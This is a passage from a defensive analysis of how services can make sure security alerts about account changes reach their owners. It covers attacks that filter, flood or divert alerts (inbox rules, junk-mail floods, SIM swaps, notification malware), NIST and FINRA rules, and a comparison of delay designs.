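*N* is easy to underestimate. An attacker who changes the email address but not the password doesn't lock out the owner, who may sign in several times without looking at the contact details. The service can help by showing a notice of the change at every sign-in for the next few weeks, as long as nobody can dismiss it from a session that began before the change.

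Thirty days, the minimum in both US rules, is a sensible default for accounts that people use at least monthly. The service should count the 30 days from the end of the hold. Microsoft's hold lasts 30 days, so if Microsoft counted from the request, the old details would expire just as the new ones took effect.

No fixed delay is long enough for an account that its owner has abandoned. The former Mastra contributor had not published anything for 16 months and might not have noticed an alert for many more months. If someone changes the email address of a dormant account, the service could use an approval hold or suspend the account's permissions until another project member restores them. SafeDep points out that npm does not remove publishing rights from inactive accounts, so the contributor's old login still gave access to every Mastra package.

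### Cancelling from the old address

If the attacker has changed the password, the owner can't sign in to object, so the alert needs to let them cancel the change without signing in. This option must work for as long as the old contact details receive alerts. After the hold ends, the change has already taken effect, so cancelling must reverse it and also cancel any pending requests the attacker made afterwards. The service should also sign out every session and revoke any access tokens.

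Cancelling a change of address should not automatically let the old address receive password-reset links. If it did, anyone with access to the old mailbox could cancel a genuine change, request a reset link and take over the account. It is safer to freeze sensitive actions and ask both sides for other proof of identity. An attacker could still freeze the account this way, but that is a much smaller problem than a takeover.

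A service also should not require approval from the old address. People often change their email address because they have left a job or forgotten a password and can no longer open the old mailbox. Allowing objections from the old address only makes them wait, whereas requiring its approval would prevent them from making the change.

### When the old address no longer belongs to the owner

One objection is that many old addresses no longer reach the owner. Bursztein and colleagues estimated in 2014 that 7% of the secondary email addresses on Google accounts had been recycled, meaning the provider had let an inactive address expire and someone else could register it. About 5% of recovery emails bounced, mainly because owners had mistyped their address. If the two groups don't overlap and alerts fail at the same rates, about one alert in eight would miss the owner. These figures are old, and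 people probably neglect their backup addresses more than their main ones.

Recovery succeeded more often by text message (81% of cases) than by email (75%), partly because people tend to keep their phone number up to date. This is another reason to send an alert to the phone number when the email address changes.

An alert that bounces does little harm, because the change goes ahead unless somebody objects, and the service can see that it needs to try another channel. A recycled address is worse, because a stranger receives the alert. Google stopped offering recovery by email if it saw any sign that someone else had taken over the address. A service can apply the same test to alerts and not send a cancel link to a suspect address.

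An attacker can take over an old contact address by registering its expired domain. In May 2026, an npm account that had been inactive for 1,476 days published three malicious versions of the node-ipc package. Carta (2026) reports in *node-ipc Compromised* that the account's contact address used the domain of a software company that no longer seems to exist. Someone had re-registered the expired domain 65 days before the malicious versions appeared and set it up to receive email. Carta's best guess is that the attacker then had npm send a password-reset link there, though he has no direct evidence.

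If he is right, the attacker held the old address from the start and had no need to change it. No email change would have triggered the June hold, and any alert to the address would have gone to the attacker. The address would also have passed a 30-day age test, because it had been on file for years. The age of an address is a useful check only if the owner has kept control of the address. A service can ask owners to confirm their address from time to time, and stop trusting one if its domain has expired or changed hands. Carta's company had used public records to flag this domain 15 days before the attack.

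The hardest case is when an abuser controls the old contact details. Someone leaving a violent partner may need to move their phone line off a shared account, and an alert sent to the old contact details could reveal the move to the partner. US law gives survivors a right to request such a line separation. Since July 2024, the telephone rule has not required notice of changes made in connection with these requests.

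The exemption is narrow because attackers would use it every time if anyone could stop the alert by ticking a box. Other services could offer a similarly narrow exemption by letting people at risk ask trained staff to withhold the alert, and by checking their identity more thoroughly. When staff withhold an alert, the service should also stop accepting cancellations from the old address, or the abuser could undo the change.

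## Stopping attackers from filtering, flooding or diverting alerts

An owner may miss an alert even if nobody has changed their contact details. An attacker can delete it from the mailbox, bury it under junk mail, divert the phone number it goes to, or dismiss it on an infected phone. These methods require different access and leave different signs.

| Form of suppression | What the attacker needs | What the owner may notice | Where the alert ends up |
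|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox rule | A signed-in session in the mailbox | Missing emails, or an unfamiliar rule in the settings | Deleted, or in a folder the owner rarely opens |
| Flood of junk mail | Only the email address | Hundreds or thousands of unexpected emails | In the inbox or junk folder, among the rest |
| Diverted phone number | A phone company that moves the number | A phone with no signal | On the attacker's phone |
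| Phone malware | An app with far-reaching permissions on the owner's phone | Often nothing | Often still inside the service's own app |

### The Storm-2657 payroll thefts

Storm-2657 is Microsoft's name for a group of criminals who divert salaries. In the first half of 2025 they went after employees of US organisations, particularly universities, through Workday, an online system for personnel and payroll. The thefts went roughly as follows:

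1. The attackers emailed staff about an illness on campus, a misconduct report or a change to their benefits. A link led to a fake login page that captured the login code along with the password. Some accounts had no second login factor to steal.
2. In the employee's mailbox, the attackers created a rule that deleted or hid emails from Workday.
3. They opened Workday through single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for several systems.
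4. They enrolled their own phone number as a login factor, either in Workday or in Duo, a service for approving logins.
5. They replaced the employee's bank account with one they controlled, so future salary payments went there.

Once the attackers had enrolled their own phone, they could keep signing in without the employee's approval. This presumably also removed an unintended warning, because the employee's phone would no longer show approval requests for sign-ins the employee hadn't started.

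Workday often emails employees when their payment details change, and the rule was meant to delete those emails. A new bank account makes no difference until payday, so the wait acted as an unplanned security delay. For someone paid monthly, a change on a random day leaves about 15 days on average, minus the time payroll needs to prepare the payments. That is longer than the 12 hours at GXS or the 72 hours at npm. But with the alerts deleted, an employee who didn't happen to check Workday would find out only when the salary failed to arrive, too late to use the delay.

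Microsoft counted 11 compromised accounts at three universities that attackers used to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 email accounts at 25 universities. The count of 11 may leave out accounts that the attackers robbed but didn't use for phishing. Most of the nearly 6,000 recipients presumably never entered a password. Microsoft doesn't say how many people had their salary stolen.

In one organisation, the attackers sent a phishing email to 500 people, and about 10% reported it. About 50 reports are enough to start a search for new inbox rules, even if the people whose accounts were taken over noticed nothing.

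### What an inbox rule adds

An intruder can also delete alerts by hand, but the owner may see them first. If the intruder deletes an alert 30 minutes after it arrives, and the owner checks their email every two hours, the owner has a 25% chance of seeing it before it's deleted. The owner's phone may show it sooner. A mailbox rule prevents this because it acts as the email arrives, and the attacker can create it before doing anything that triggers an alert.

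*Mailbox rules in O365*, a study by the security company Proofpoint, found that about 10% of the Microsoft 365 accounts compromised in the last quarter of 2025 had a malicious mailbox rule created shortly after the break-in. The fastest rule appeared after about five seconds, which suggests a script. VPNCentral's *Microsoft 365 mailbox rules let hackers quietly intercept sensitive business emails* gives 40% and eight seconds for the same research, while SC Media's *Microsoft 365 mailbox rules abused for exfiltration, persistence* gives 10%, as Proofpoint does.

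The 10% includes rules that forward mail to the attacker and leaves out attackers who delete messages by hand, so it is not the share of takeovers in which the owner missed an alert. Hive Pro's *Payroll Pirates Abuse AiTM Phishing to Compromise Microsoft 365* describes a later payroll campaign in which the attackers mostly read emails quietly and created rules in only a few cases. An intruder could therefore still be in a mailbox that has no suspicious rules.

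Malicious rules are easy to recognise once someone looks. The five most common names in Proofpoint's data consist only of dots or semicolons and make up about 43% of the total. The rules typically delete messages or move them to folders such as Archive or Conversation History. When attackers use university accounts to send spam, the rules often hide all incoming mail. An owner will probably notice an empty inbox within a day or two, but could go months without noticing that emails from one payroll system are missing.

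A rule can also hide alerts from a service that the owner has never used. In one of Proofpoint's cases, the attacker made a rule for emails from addresses containing "zoho", then signed up for the email provider Zoho with the victim's address. The rule moved Zoho's verification codes to a folder for news feeds, where the attacker collected them. A similar rule could hide a bank's email telling someone about a new account in their name.

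Mailbox rules keep working after a password reset. An owner who has regained a mailbox should therefore delete unfamiliar rules and forwarding addresses, sign out every session, and remove any connected apps they don't recognise, or the next alert may disappear too.

### Checks before a new filter

Since 2023, Gmail has assessed the session whenever someone creates, edits or imports a filter (Gmail's name for an inbox rule), adds a forwarding address, or turns on IMAP, which lets other email programs read the mailbox. If the session looks risky, Gmail asks for further proof of identity, such as a second-factor code. Google's *Stronger protection for additional sensitive actions taken in Gmail* (2023) explains that if the person fails or abandons this check, the owner's trusted devices receive a "Critical security alert". An attacker who tries to hide one alert may therefore trigger another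 on a device they don't control.

The check works only if Gmail flags the session as risky. An attacker with remote control of the owner's computer, like the one in the axios takeover, may look like the owner. A phisher who has tricked someone out of one login code may also be able to get a second. At launch, the check didn't cover people who sign in to Google through another company's login system, which many employers use, or actions outside Google's own products. It also doesn't stop an intruder from deleting alerts by hand.

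Mail providers could apply a security delay to new filters. For the first few days, a filter that deletes or hides mail would leave security alerts in the inbox. The provider would need a reliable list of the addresses that send such alerts, and phishers would try to get their own addresses added.

Microsoft 365 is stricter about forwarding and by default blocks automatic forwarding to addresses outside the organisation. Microsoft's documentation says the sender gets an error message naming the reason, so a bank that receives this error after sending an alert knows that the customer's mailbox was set to forward it. Most such cases are probably innocent, but the bank could easily send the alert through another channel. The block does not affect forwarding to a colleague's mailbox, or rules that delete or move messages, so it would not have stopped the rules against Workday mail.

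### Notices that a filter can't hide

Gmail displays a notice in the inbox for the first week after someone turns on forwarding or sets up a filter that forwards some mail. The notice shows the address that receives the messages. It is part of the page, not an email, so a filter can't move or delete it.

The notice has several gaps. Google's *Automatically forward Gmail messages to another account* describes no notice for filters that only delete or archive mail, which matter most for alerts. An attacker can also set up forwarding, wait eight days and then request the sensitive action. Google sends a verification link before it starts forwarding, but the link goes to the new address, so it confirms only that the attacker has access to that address. Someone who reads their Gmail in a different email program may not see the notice.

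A better notice would appear whenever a recent filter has hidden an email from a bank, a payroll system or another service that sends security alerts. It could read "A filter created on Tuesday deleted 2 messages from your bank". Like the notice of changed contact details, it would stay until the owner signed in again and dismissed it. This would still fail against an attacker working in the owner's browser.

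### Linking a new rule to a later account change

Deleting emails from a payroll system and changing banks are both common, but doing both on the same day is much less so. Microsoft's security software, Defender, can therefore detect a new inbox rule targeting Workday emails followed by a Workday session. In the audit log of one theft, the rule and the change to the payment details both date from 14 August 2025.

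Suppose, as an illustration, that an organisation has 10,000 employees. In a given month, one in 1,000 creates a rule that hides payroll emails, and one in 200 changes their bank details. Investigating every such rule would mean 10 cases a month, and investigating every bank change would mean 50. If the two are independent, the expected number of employees who innocently do both in the same month is

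10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/200 = 0.05,

or about one false alarm every 20 months. Real false alarms would be somewhat more frequent, since a person who is tidying up their payroll settings might do both. But they would still be rare enough for someone to phone the employee each time.

Defender can also flag suspicious rules automatically. Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies* describes a detection that looks for rules that delete or move messages and compares them with what is normal in the organisation. Since June 2025, Microsoft has been moving such detections to a newer system that updates them automatically. Once a rule is flagged, an analyst may have to decide whether it is malicious. Microsoft's *Alert classification for suspicious inbox manipulation rules* suggests checking the rule's keywords and destination folder, whether it applies to all incoming mail,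 and whether the user normally signs in from the location and internet provider involved.

This kind of detection needs someone who can see both the mailbox and the account. An employer can see both if it has connected Workday to Defender. A bank can't see inside a customer's Gmail, and Google doesn't know what the customer has changed at the bank. Detection can also be slow. Defender doesn't raise all of its alerts during its first seven days, and data from connected services can take several hours to arrive. That lag hardly matters when payday is two weeks away, but it could use up most of a 12-hour delay at a bank.

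Who gets the warning also matters. An older automated process described by Microsoft disables the malicious rule and emails both the user and the user's manager. The manager's copy is more useful because an attacker may still have access to the user's mailbox, but the manager's mailbox could be compromised too. In Proofpoint's payroll case, the attacker used an accounting specialist's mailbox to phish 45 colleagues and took over the account of the chief executive's assistant.

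Defender can also act before anyone reads an alert. Microsoft (2026) described in September how the software contains a compromised account while the attack is still going on. In an earlier case of attempted payment fraud, Microsoft combined evidence of an unfamiliar sign-in, a new inbox rule, and an email the attacker sent and then deleted. Containing an account by mistake locks an employee out of their work, so automatic containment is best kept for combinations of evidence as strong as this one.

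### Floods of junk mail

An attacker can flood a mailbox without having access to it, by running a program that enters the victim's address into thousands of newsletter sign-up forms. The confirmation emails arrive within minutes. Proofpoint's *Subscription bombing hides real cyberattacks* points out that these emails come from real businesses, so filters that look for suspicious senders, links or attachments tend to let them through.

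Email flooding dates back to at least 1996, when a stockbroker received 25,000 emails, and the aim is often to hide specific messages that arrive during the flood (Payer and Wüest, 2026). Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was receiving more reports of such floods in February 2026, according to its *Week 6* (2026). In many cases, the attacker had already got into the victim's online bank or shop account and triggered a transaction, and the flood buried the security alert or the confirmation.

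An owner who spends three seconds on each of 2,000 emails needs 100 minutes to go through them. Searching for the names of their bank, broker and phone company takes only a minute or two, but they will only think to do it if they realise that the flood may be hiding an alert. A sudden flood is itself a warning, so an owner who gets one should sign in to their important accounts directly and look for pending actions.

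Some attackers also exploit the confusion by phoning the victim or contacting them on Microsoft Teams, pretending to be IT support, and offering to stop the emails (Gandhi, 2025, *Protection Against Email Bombs with Microsoft Defender for Office 365*). An owner who accepts the help may give the attacker control of the computer as well.

In May 2025 Microsoft began rolling out a detection that tracks how many messages a person receives from different sources over time and sends suspected floods to the Junk folder. Gandhi reports that it blocked 20,000 to 30,000 emails a day across 200 to 300 users, or about 100 per user per day. The detection could in principle send the real alert to Junk too, particularly if the owner has never had an email from that sender. Microsoft still honours the user's list of safe senders, so owners can protect alerts by adding their bank's address to it.

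Two comments from a customer under Gandhi's post suggest that the detection is imperfect. The customer wrote that floods had hit the organisation twice and that Microsoft had not blocked the latest one, and later reported receiving a warning about a flood and a fake support call eight hours after they happened. One customer's experience isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but a warning that arrived eight hours late would leave the owner only four hours of a 12-hour delay.

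Floods work best against short delays. A brief flood may be enough to hide a single alert during a three-hour delay. If the delay lasts three days and the service sends another alert each morning, the attacker has to keep the flood going or restart it each time, and the owner has more chances to work out what is happening.

### Diverted phone numbers and texts

A SIM swap moves the owner's number to a SIM card that the attacker holds, so the attacker receives the owner's calls and texts. The service's records then show an alert as delivered even though it went to the attacker's phone.

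When an attacker takes over the owner's phone number, the owner's phone loses its mobile signal. People at home on Wi-Fi may not notice for hours, because messaging apps and email still work, and the attacker can choose to do this at night. App notifications usually continue too, because they don't depend on the number. A service with an app should also send alerts there, provided that someone who controls the number can't use it to sign in and turn the notifications off.

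An attacker can also divert only calls by setting up call forwarding on the number. This is harder to notice than a SIM swap because the phone keeps its signal and texts still arrive. An attacker can also divert only texts, for example through a business texting service that wrongly accepts the attacker's claim to the number. Sending both a text and a call to the same number therefore gives some protection against these narrower diversions, but none against a SIM swap.

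Many phone companies let customers lock their number so that nobody can move it without an extra step. A lock doesn't help if a dishonest employee can override it, or if an attacker can switch it off after breaking into the customer's online account with the phone company.

Some phone companies also let a bank check how recently a number moved to a new SIM card. If it moved yesterday, the bank can send the alert by email, app or letter as well. Many of the customers this flags will have bought a new phone, and they will just get an extra message. The check doesn't detect call forwarding or texts diverted by other means.

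A delay of several days helps more against a SIM swap than against an inbox rule, since an owner with a dead phone is likely to call the phone company fairly soon. Suppose the owner gets the number back on day 2 of a three-day delay. The owner never sees a text the bank sent on day 0, but if the bank sends another on day 2, the owner has a day left to object.

Fewer services may rely on texted login codes in future. ChangePilot's *5 Microsoft 365 security and governance changes IT teams need to know* reports that Microsoft started moving business users from text and voice codes to passkeys in September 2026. This makes a stolen phone number less useful for breaking into accounts, but an attacker can still use it to divert alerts sent by text.

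### Malware that dismisses notifications

On Android phones, an app with permission to read notifications can also dismiss them. People grant this permission for ordinary reasons, such as showing messages on a smartwatch, so a malicious app's request for it may not seem odd. An app the owner has set as the default for text messages can delete them. The accessibility permission, intended for screen readers and similar aids, is more dangerous because it can let malware read the screen and press buttons. Ordinary iPhone apps can't dismiss other apps' notifications.

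Malware of this kind is hard to notice because the phone still appears to work normally. The service can confirm that it sent the notification, and perhaps that the phone received it, but not that the owner saw it. It can also record whether anyone opened the alert and, if nobody has after a few hours, try a different device.

The alert should also stay in the app until the owner deals with it. A bank can show a pending transfer on the app's first screen, so if malware dismisses the notification, the owner still sees the transfer when they open the app. This works against malware that can only dismiss notifications. Malware with accessibility permission may press the button that closes the message or cover it with a fake screen.

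A bank's app can also look for other apps with these permissions and refuse sensitive actions while a suspicious one is active. But a blind customer's screen reader has the same permission as the malware. The bank can make exceptions for well-known accessibility apps, but the check will still inconvenience some customers and miss malware that controls the phone in another way.

### Sending a second alert outside the mailbox

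The Storm-2657 attackers controlled the employee's mailbox and Workday account, but Microsoft doesn't describe them taking over the employee's phone or number. A text to the number on file before the change would probably have reached the employee days before payday. A message on the university's chat system would have been a worse choice, because the same single sign-on may well open both the chat and the mailbox, which would let the attacker delete the message.

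A Workday spokesperson quoted in The Record's *'Payroll pirate' hackers diverting salary payments from university employees, Microsoft says* advised customers to add extra steps around payroll changes. One such step could be a phone call. Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* describes another group that wrote to personnel departments in Canada from employees' own mailboxes, asking to change the employees' direct deposit details. Before sending these requests, the attackers created a rule that moved any email containing "direct deposit" or "bank" to the Conversation History folder.

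In one case, the personnel department unknowingly replied to the attackers with instructions for making the change. The rule hid the reply from the employee, and the attackers followed the instructions in Workday and received the employee's pay. If the department had phoned the employee on the number already on file, the employee could have said that the request was false.

A call takes staff time, and it fails if the attacker has diverted the number or the employee doesn't pick up. The caller also has to ignore any new number in the email, since an attacker who can write as the employee could have supplied it.

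## Choosing where alerts go and what happens if nobody answers

A service usually can't tell which of a customer's alert channels an attacker has reached, so it has to decide in advance where each alert goes, whether anyone besides the owner gets one, and what happens to the pending request if nobody answers.

### NIST's rules for sending alerts

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) include a short set of sending rules in SP 800-63B-4, the volume on login security. NIST writes the guidelines for US government services, but any service can adopt the rules, which work as follows:

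1. Certain events trigger an alert. They include adding a new means of login, recovering an account and issuing a replacement recovery code.
2. The service looks up the notification addresses stored in the account. These can be email addresses, phone numbers, app notifications or postal addresses, and the service must support at least two per account.
3. It sends the alert to all of them except the postal addresses.
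4. It must also send a letter if the account has no other kind of address, or if someone has recovered an account at the highest of NIST's three levels of login security. The same applies after any recovery if the only other address on the account is the one that received the recovery code.

An alert about a new login method must also be sent by a mechanism independent of the transaction that added it. A message on the page where someone has just enrolled a new phone doesn't count, because an attacker who enrolled the phone would see it instead of the owner.

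The same logic applies to recovery codes. Suppose an account has one email address and one postal address, and someone who says they have lost their login enters a recovery code that the service emailed them. If that person is an attacker who controls the email account, an alert sent there reaches only the attacker, while a letter might reach the owner.

The rule is based only on which address received the code, so it misses cases where one address can be used to take over another. In the brokerage example, the main mailbox could be used to reset the backup mailbox. If the customer had listed both as notification addresses, an attacker could receive the code in one and delete the alert in the other, and NIST would not require a letter. A stricter rule would require a letter unless at least one other address is out of reach of whoever received the code.

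The letter may also come too late. NIST lets an emailed recovery code last up to 24 hours and doesn't require a wait between the alert and the recovery. An attacker could get into the account within minutes, days before the letter arrives. A service that relies on letters therefore needs a security delay longer than the delivery time.

Many accounts will have only one address. NIST requires the service to support two, but only recommends that the service encourage customers to keep several.

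### When the notification address itself changes

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) don't clearly require services to send alerts to a customer's old contact details after those details change. *Subscriber Accounts*, in the volume on identity checks, requires a service to notify the customer of any update to their account information but doesn't say at which address. SP 800-63B-4 sends alerts to the addresses "stored in the subscriber account", which could mean only the new one after a change. The volume on signing in through another company refers readers to SP 800-63B-4 for notices about login changes.

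None of these passages requires an alert to the old address, so a service could comply and still send the alert to the attacker. The US telephone rule is stricter because it forbids sending the notice to the new details. A service that adopts NIST's rules should also specify that alerts go to the addresses on file before the request.

### Alerting a second person

NIST allows a service to notify someone the owner has designated. Someone like a sister in another city is a good choice, because an attacker who has taken over the owner's mailbox, phone number and laptop probably hasn't taken over hers too.

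US brokerage firms already have a version of this. FINRA, the body that oversees them, requires firms to ask customers for a trusted contact, an adult the firm may contact about the account, though customers can decline. If a firm has repeatedly failed to reach a customer, it can ask the trusted contact for the customer's current contact details.

The trusted contact also hears about some blocked payments. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets a firm hold a withdrawal or trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer. The customer must be at least 65, or an adult who the firm believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. Within two business days, the firm must tell the trusted contact and everyone authorised to use the account about the hold and the reason for it.

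The firm does not have to notify anyone who is unavailable or who it reasonably believes is involved. The rule covers people who misuse a power of attorney, and a son who is emptying his mother's account may well be her trusted contact. A notice would warn him that the firm suspected him. FINRA also lets the firm withhold the notice while it investigates whether someone is involved, but the firm should send it if the person turns out not to be.

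These holds begin with a suspicion, whereas most security delays begin automatically. An automated service can't judge whether the second person, such as a customer's son, is honest, so it should let that person pause a request but not approve it. A mistaken or malicious contact could then cause a delay but not a theft. Without revealing the balance, the service can tell the contact that someone has asked to change the bank details on the owner's account, and ask the contact to phone the owner.

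An attacker who is signed in may try to replace the trusted contact first. The service should delay this change and alert the previous contact, as it should for any other change of contact details. NASAA (2026), an association of securities regulators, asked FINRA to clarify how firms should use and verify trusted contacts.

Many customers have no trusted contact on file. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which 42% of investors had named one, up from 38% in 2021. Just over half had not, but nearly half of those said they would if asked. If all of them did so, about two-thirds of investors would have a trusted contact.

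### Warnings from other companies

A bank can't see inside a customer's mailbox, but the mailbox provider may know that someone has taken it over and could warn the bank. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops login standards, has approved three final specifications for passing on such warnings. One of them, the Shared Signals Framework, covers how companies deliver the warnings to each other. The foundation lists Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters.

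*OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0* (Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues, 2025) defines the signals that matter most for alerts. The responses in the right-hand column are suggestions for an alert sender and are not part of the specification.

| Signal | Meaning | What an alert sender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Account disabled, reason "hijacking" | The provider has shut down an account that someone took over | Resend pending alerts through other channels |
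| Credential compromise | The provider has found that a password or other login secret is compromised | Add a channel that doesn't depend on the account |
| Identifier recycled | The email address or phone number now belongs to someone else | Stop sending alerts there |
| Recovery information changed | Someone has, for example, added or removed a recovery email address | Send alerts elsewhere as well for a few weeks |

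Users should be able to opt out of these signals, but under the specification the signals continue for a while after the request, mainly so that a hijacker can't switch them off immediately. Services could do the same with their own alert settings, for example by continuing to send text alerts for about a week after someone turns them off.

Google's *Protect user accounts with Cross-Account Protection* explains how a service can receive signals about customers who sign in with Google. If Google reports that a customer's account has been compromised, the document suggests that the service could stop sending account recovery emails to the customer's Gmail address. The service should also stop relying on that address for alerts.

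The coverage has large gaps. Google sends signals only about users who have given the service access to their profile or email address, usually by signing in with Google, so a bank that only has a customer's Gmail address on file receives none. The supported signals include disabled accounts and forced password changes, but not recycled addresses or changed recovery information. Google also retries a failed delivery only a limited number of times, so a service whose receiver is down too long can miss a warning permanently.

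Google also can't report a hijacking it hasn't detected. It may never detect an intruder who deletes only one alert, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a mailbox is safe.

A late warning of a compromise can still help if the delay is still running. NIST advises services to review an account's activity when they hear of a suspected compromise. Suppose a bank emails a customer on Monday about a pending transfer, then learns on Wednesday that someone has hijacked the mailbox. The bank should assume the customer never saw Monday's alert, send another by a different route, and restart the delay.

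### When an alert bounces

US telephone rules let a phone company treat a customer's silence as consent to use their calling records for certain kinds of marketing, if the company first sends a notice and meets the conditions in 47 CFR 64.2008(d), on eCFR. It must wait at least 30 days, tell the customer how long the wait is, and offer a free way to object at any hour. The 30 days start when the company emails the notice, or on the third day after it mails a letter.

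If the email comes back as undeliverable, the company must send the notice in another form before treating the customer as having received it, so it can't take silence after the bounced email as consent. The rule doesn't say when the 30 days start in that case, but presumably they start with the new notice.

For other uses of the same records, the company needs the customer's express consent, however long it waits. The law therefore applies a self-expiring delay to some uses of the records and an approval hold to others.

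Phone companies must also report to the regulator within five business days if their opt-out system fails for more than a few isolated customers. A service should monitor the cancel links in its security alerts at least as closely. If the links stop working on a Friday evening, every attack whose security delay ends that weekend could succeed, even if the owners read their alerts.

The comparison with marketing is limited because nobody is trying to stop phone customers from seeing a privacy notice. A bounce reveals an abandoned mailbox or a mistyped address, but an attacker's filter doesn't cause one because the mail server accepts the message before the filter deletes it.

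### Why delivery doesn't prove reading

Email keeps delivery and reading separate. *Message Disposition Notification* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017) defines a report that a mail program can send about what happened to a message after delivery, such as whether the program displayed it. Mail programs don't have to send these reports, and users can often refuse them.

A report that someone opened an alert doesn't show who opened it, because an intruder who opens the message before deleting it produces the same report as the owner. Some senders detect opening with a hidden image in the email, but some mail programs load images automatically, so unopened messages can look opened.

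A service that starts or shortens a delay because someone has opened the alert may be helping the attacker, who could be the one who opened it. It is safer to allow more time when there is no sign that anyone has opened the alert. To confirm that the owner knows about the request, the service needs evidence the attacker couldn't produce, such as a response made with a security key, a small device that the owner registered earlier.

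### One request under four designs

Suppose that someone signed in to a customer's brokerage account asks to send future withdrawals to a new bank account. The broker texts the phone number on file. It could handle silence in four ways:

- **Self-expiring delay:** The change takes effect after three days unless someone objects. npm's 72-hour hold also ends automatically.
- **Delay from confirmed delivery:** The three days start only when the phone network confirms that the text has reached a phone. The broker resends the text every day until then.
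- **Delay extended after a failure:** The change takes effect after three days, but if the text is still undelivered on day 2, the broker sends a letter and adds seven days.
- **Approval hold:** The change waits until the customer replies "yes" to the text.

Three customers are under attack. The reachable owner reads the text the same day. The travelling owner's phone is off until they get home on day 8. The attacker has taken over the silenced owner's number through a SIM swap. A fourth customer made the request themselves, but gave up their old number months ago and forgot to tell the broker.

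| Design | Reachable owner | Travelling owner | Silenced owner | Genuine request, dead number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-expiring delay | Cancels on day 0 | Attack succeeds on day 3 | Attack succeeds on day 3 | Change takes effect on day 3 |
| Delay from confirmed delivery | Cancels on day 0 | Cancels on day 8 | Attack succeeds on day 3 | Change never takes effect |
| Delay extended after a failure | Cancels on day 0 | Cancels on day 8 | Attack succeeds on day 3 | Change takes effect on day 10 |
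| Approval hold | Refuses on day 0 | Refuses on day 8 | Attack succeeds on day 0 | Change never takes effect |

The approval hold is the worst design for an owner whose texts go to the attacker. The attacker receives the text and replies "yes" within a minute, whereas the other designs would have left three days for someone to notice the dead phone. An approval hold is only as secure as the approval method, so if the broker required the customer's security key instead of a text reply, the attack would fail, though the owner still might not know about it.

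The two middle designs protect the travelling owner only because a text can't reach a phone that is switched off. If the broker had sent an email, the mail server would have accepted it on day 0 and the three-day delay would have started at once. With no failed delivery to extend the delay, the attack would have succeeded on day 3 under both designs. A longer trip also defeats the extension. An owner who gets home on day 12 is two days too late, whereas a delay that starts from confirmed delivery would not have begun yet.

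Approval holds are also vulnerable to what NIST calls authentication fatigue. An attacker triggers one approval request after another until the owner accepts one to make them stop. The broker can prevent most of these attacks by allowing only one open request at a time and blocking new ones for a while after a refusal.

However, an approval hold can be the quickest design for an honest customer who can respond. The change can take effect as soon as they approve it, while a self-expiring delay makes them wait three days with no benefit.

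### Lockouts

If a service requires a reply from the old phone, customers in the dead-number column will never be able to give one.

Suppose the broker gets 10,000 of these requests a year and 20 come from attackers. Of the 20 owners under attack, 12 are reachable, 5 are travelling and 3 have been silenced. Among the 9,980 genuine requests, 5%, or 499, come from customers with a dead number. The 5% is about the rate at which Google's recovery emails bounced in the study by Bursztein and colleagues.

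| Design | Successful attacks | Effect on the 499 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-expiring delay | 8 | No extra wait |
| Delay extended after a failure | 3 | Seven extra days |
| Delay from confirmed delivery | 3 | Locked out of the change |
| Approval hold, by text | 3 | Locked out of the change |
| Approval hold, by security key | 0 | Locked out, if they have lost the key too |

Extending the delay stops five more attacks than the self-expiring delay, but adds 499 × 7 = 3,493 days of waiting, or about 700 days per additional attack stopped. Starting the delay from confirmed delivery stops the same five attacks but leaves 499 customers stuck, so here it is worse than extending the delay.

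Requiring a security key stops the last three attacks. If all 499 customers had lost their keys, and checking each one's identity another way took $50 of staff time, the cost would be about $25,000, or $8,300 per attack stopped. That is cheap for accounts that hold retirement savings, but far too much for a typical games account. The cost per attack stopped depends heavily on the share of silenced owners, which nobody seems to have measured.

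The identity check also has to be strong, because attackers will claim to have lost their keys. If the owner proved their identity at sign-up, NIST allows recovery by repeating part of that process, but the service has to confirm that the person is the one who opened the account.

A reasonable default is a delay that expires on its own but gets longer whenever the service has reason to doubt that its alerts are reaching the owner, such as a bounced email, an undelivered text, a recent SIM change or a sign that the mailbox was hijacked. After one or two extensions, staff should try to reach the owner, through the trusted contact if necessary, so that the request doesn't wait forever. An approval hold makes more sense for large, irreversible actions, provided that the owner set up the means of approval well before the request.

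FINRA faces a similar trade-off. In August 2026 it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to let firms delay a transaction for up to 10 business days if they suspect fraud against any adult customer, up from five in its earlier plan. According to InvestmentNews, FINRA argued that the longer period would give firms a better chance to investigate and reach the customer, but acknowledged that it would tie up people's money for longer.

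For older and vulnerable customers, FINRA wants to raise the maximum hold from 55 to 145 business days, or about 29 weeks. A firm could add the extra time in three blocks of 30 business days if it had reported the case to an authority, kept following up and received no answer. An unanswered report would therefore prolong the hold, unlike a self-expiring delay, which ends if the owner doesn't respond. InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026) reports that the industry group supports short delays but warns that long ones could lock older people out of their accounts.

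FINRA's existing rule limits this harm by making firms judge each payment separately. A firm that holds a suspicious transfer must still let through payments it has no reason to suspect, such as regular bills. The broker in the example could do the same by holding only transfers to the new bank account and still allowing transfers to the old one. A customer whose phone number no longer works could then keep withdrawing money while the broker worked out who had made the request.

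## Getting the owner to notice and cancel in time

An alert that reaches the owner's real inbox can still fail, because the owner has to read it, believe it and act before the delay ends. In the experiment by Markert and colleagues, 68 of the 119 people remembered the alert about an unfamiliar login but didn't change their password. Fifteen had reacted spontaneously, 14 found the email suspicious, 11 said the login was their own, 8 didn't understand the email, 7 didn't care about the account, 6 were tired of such emails and 6 weren't sure what to do. The researchers attributed two of these reasons, claiming the login and not caring about the account, to the artificial setting, but the others could easily apply to a bank's alert.

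About two-thirds of the participants said they read the email at once, and most of the rest said they read it within a few hours, so an owner who hasn't opened an alert by the evening may never open it. In the earlier example, an owner had a 60% chance of seeing an alert on each further day, which is realistic only if the service sends a new one every day.

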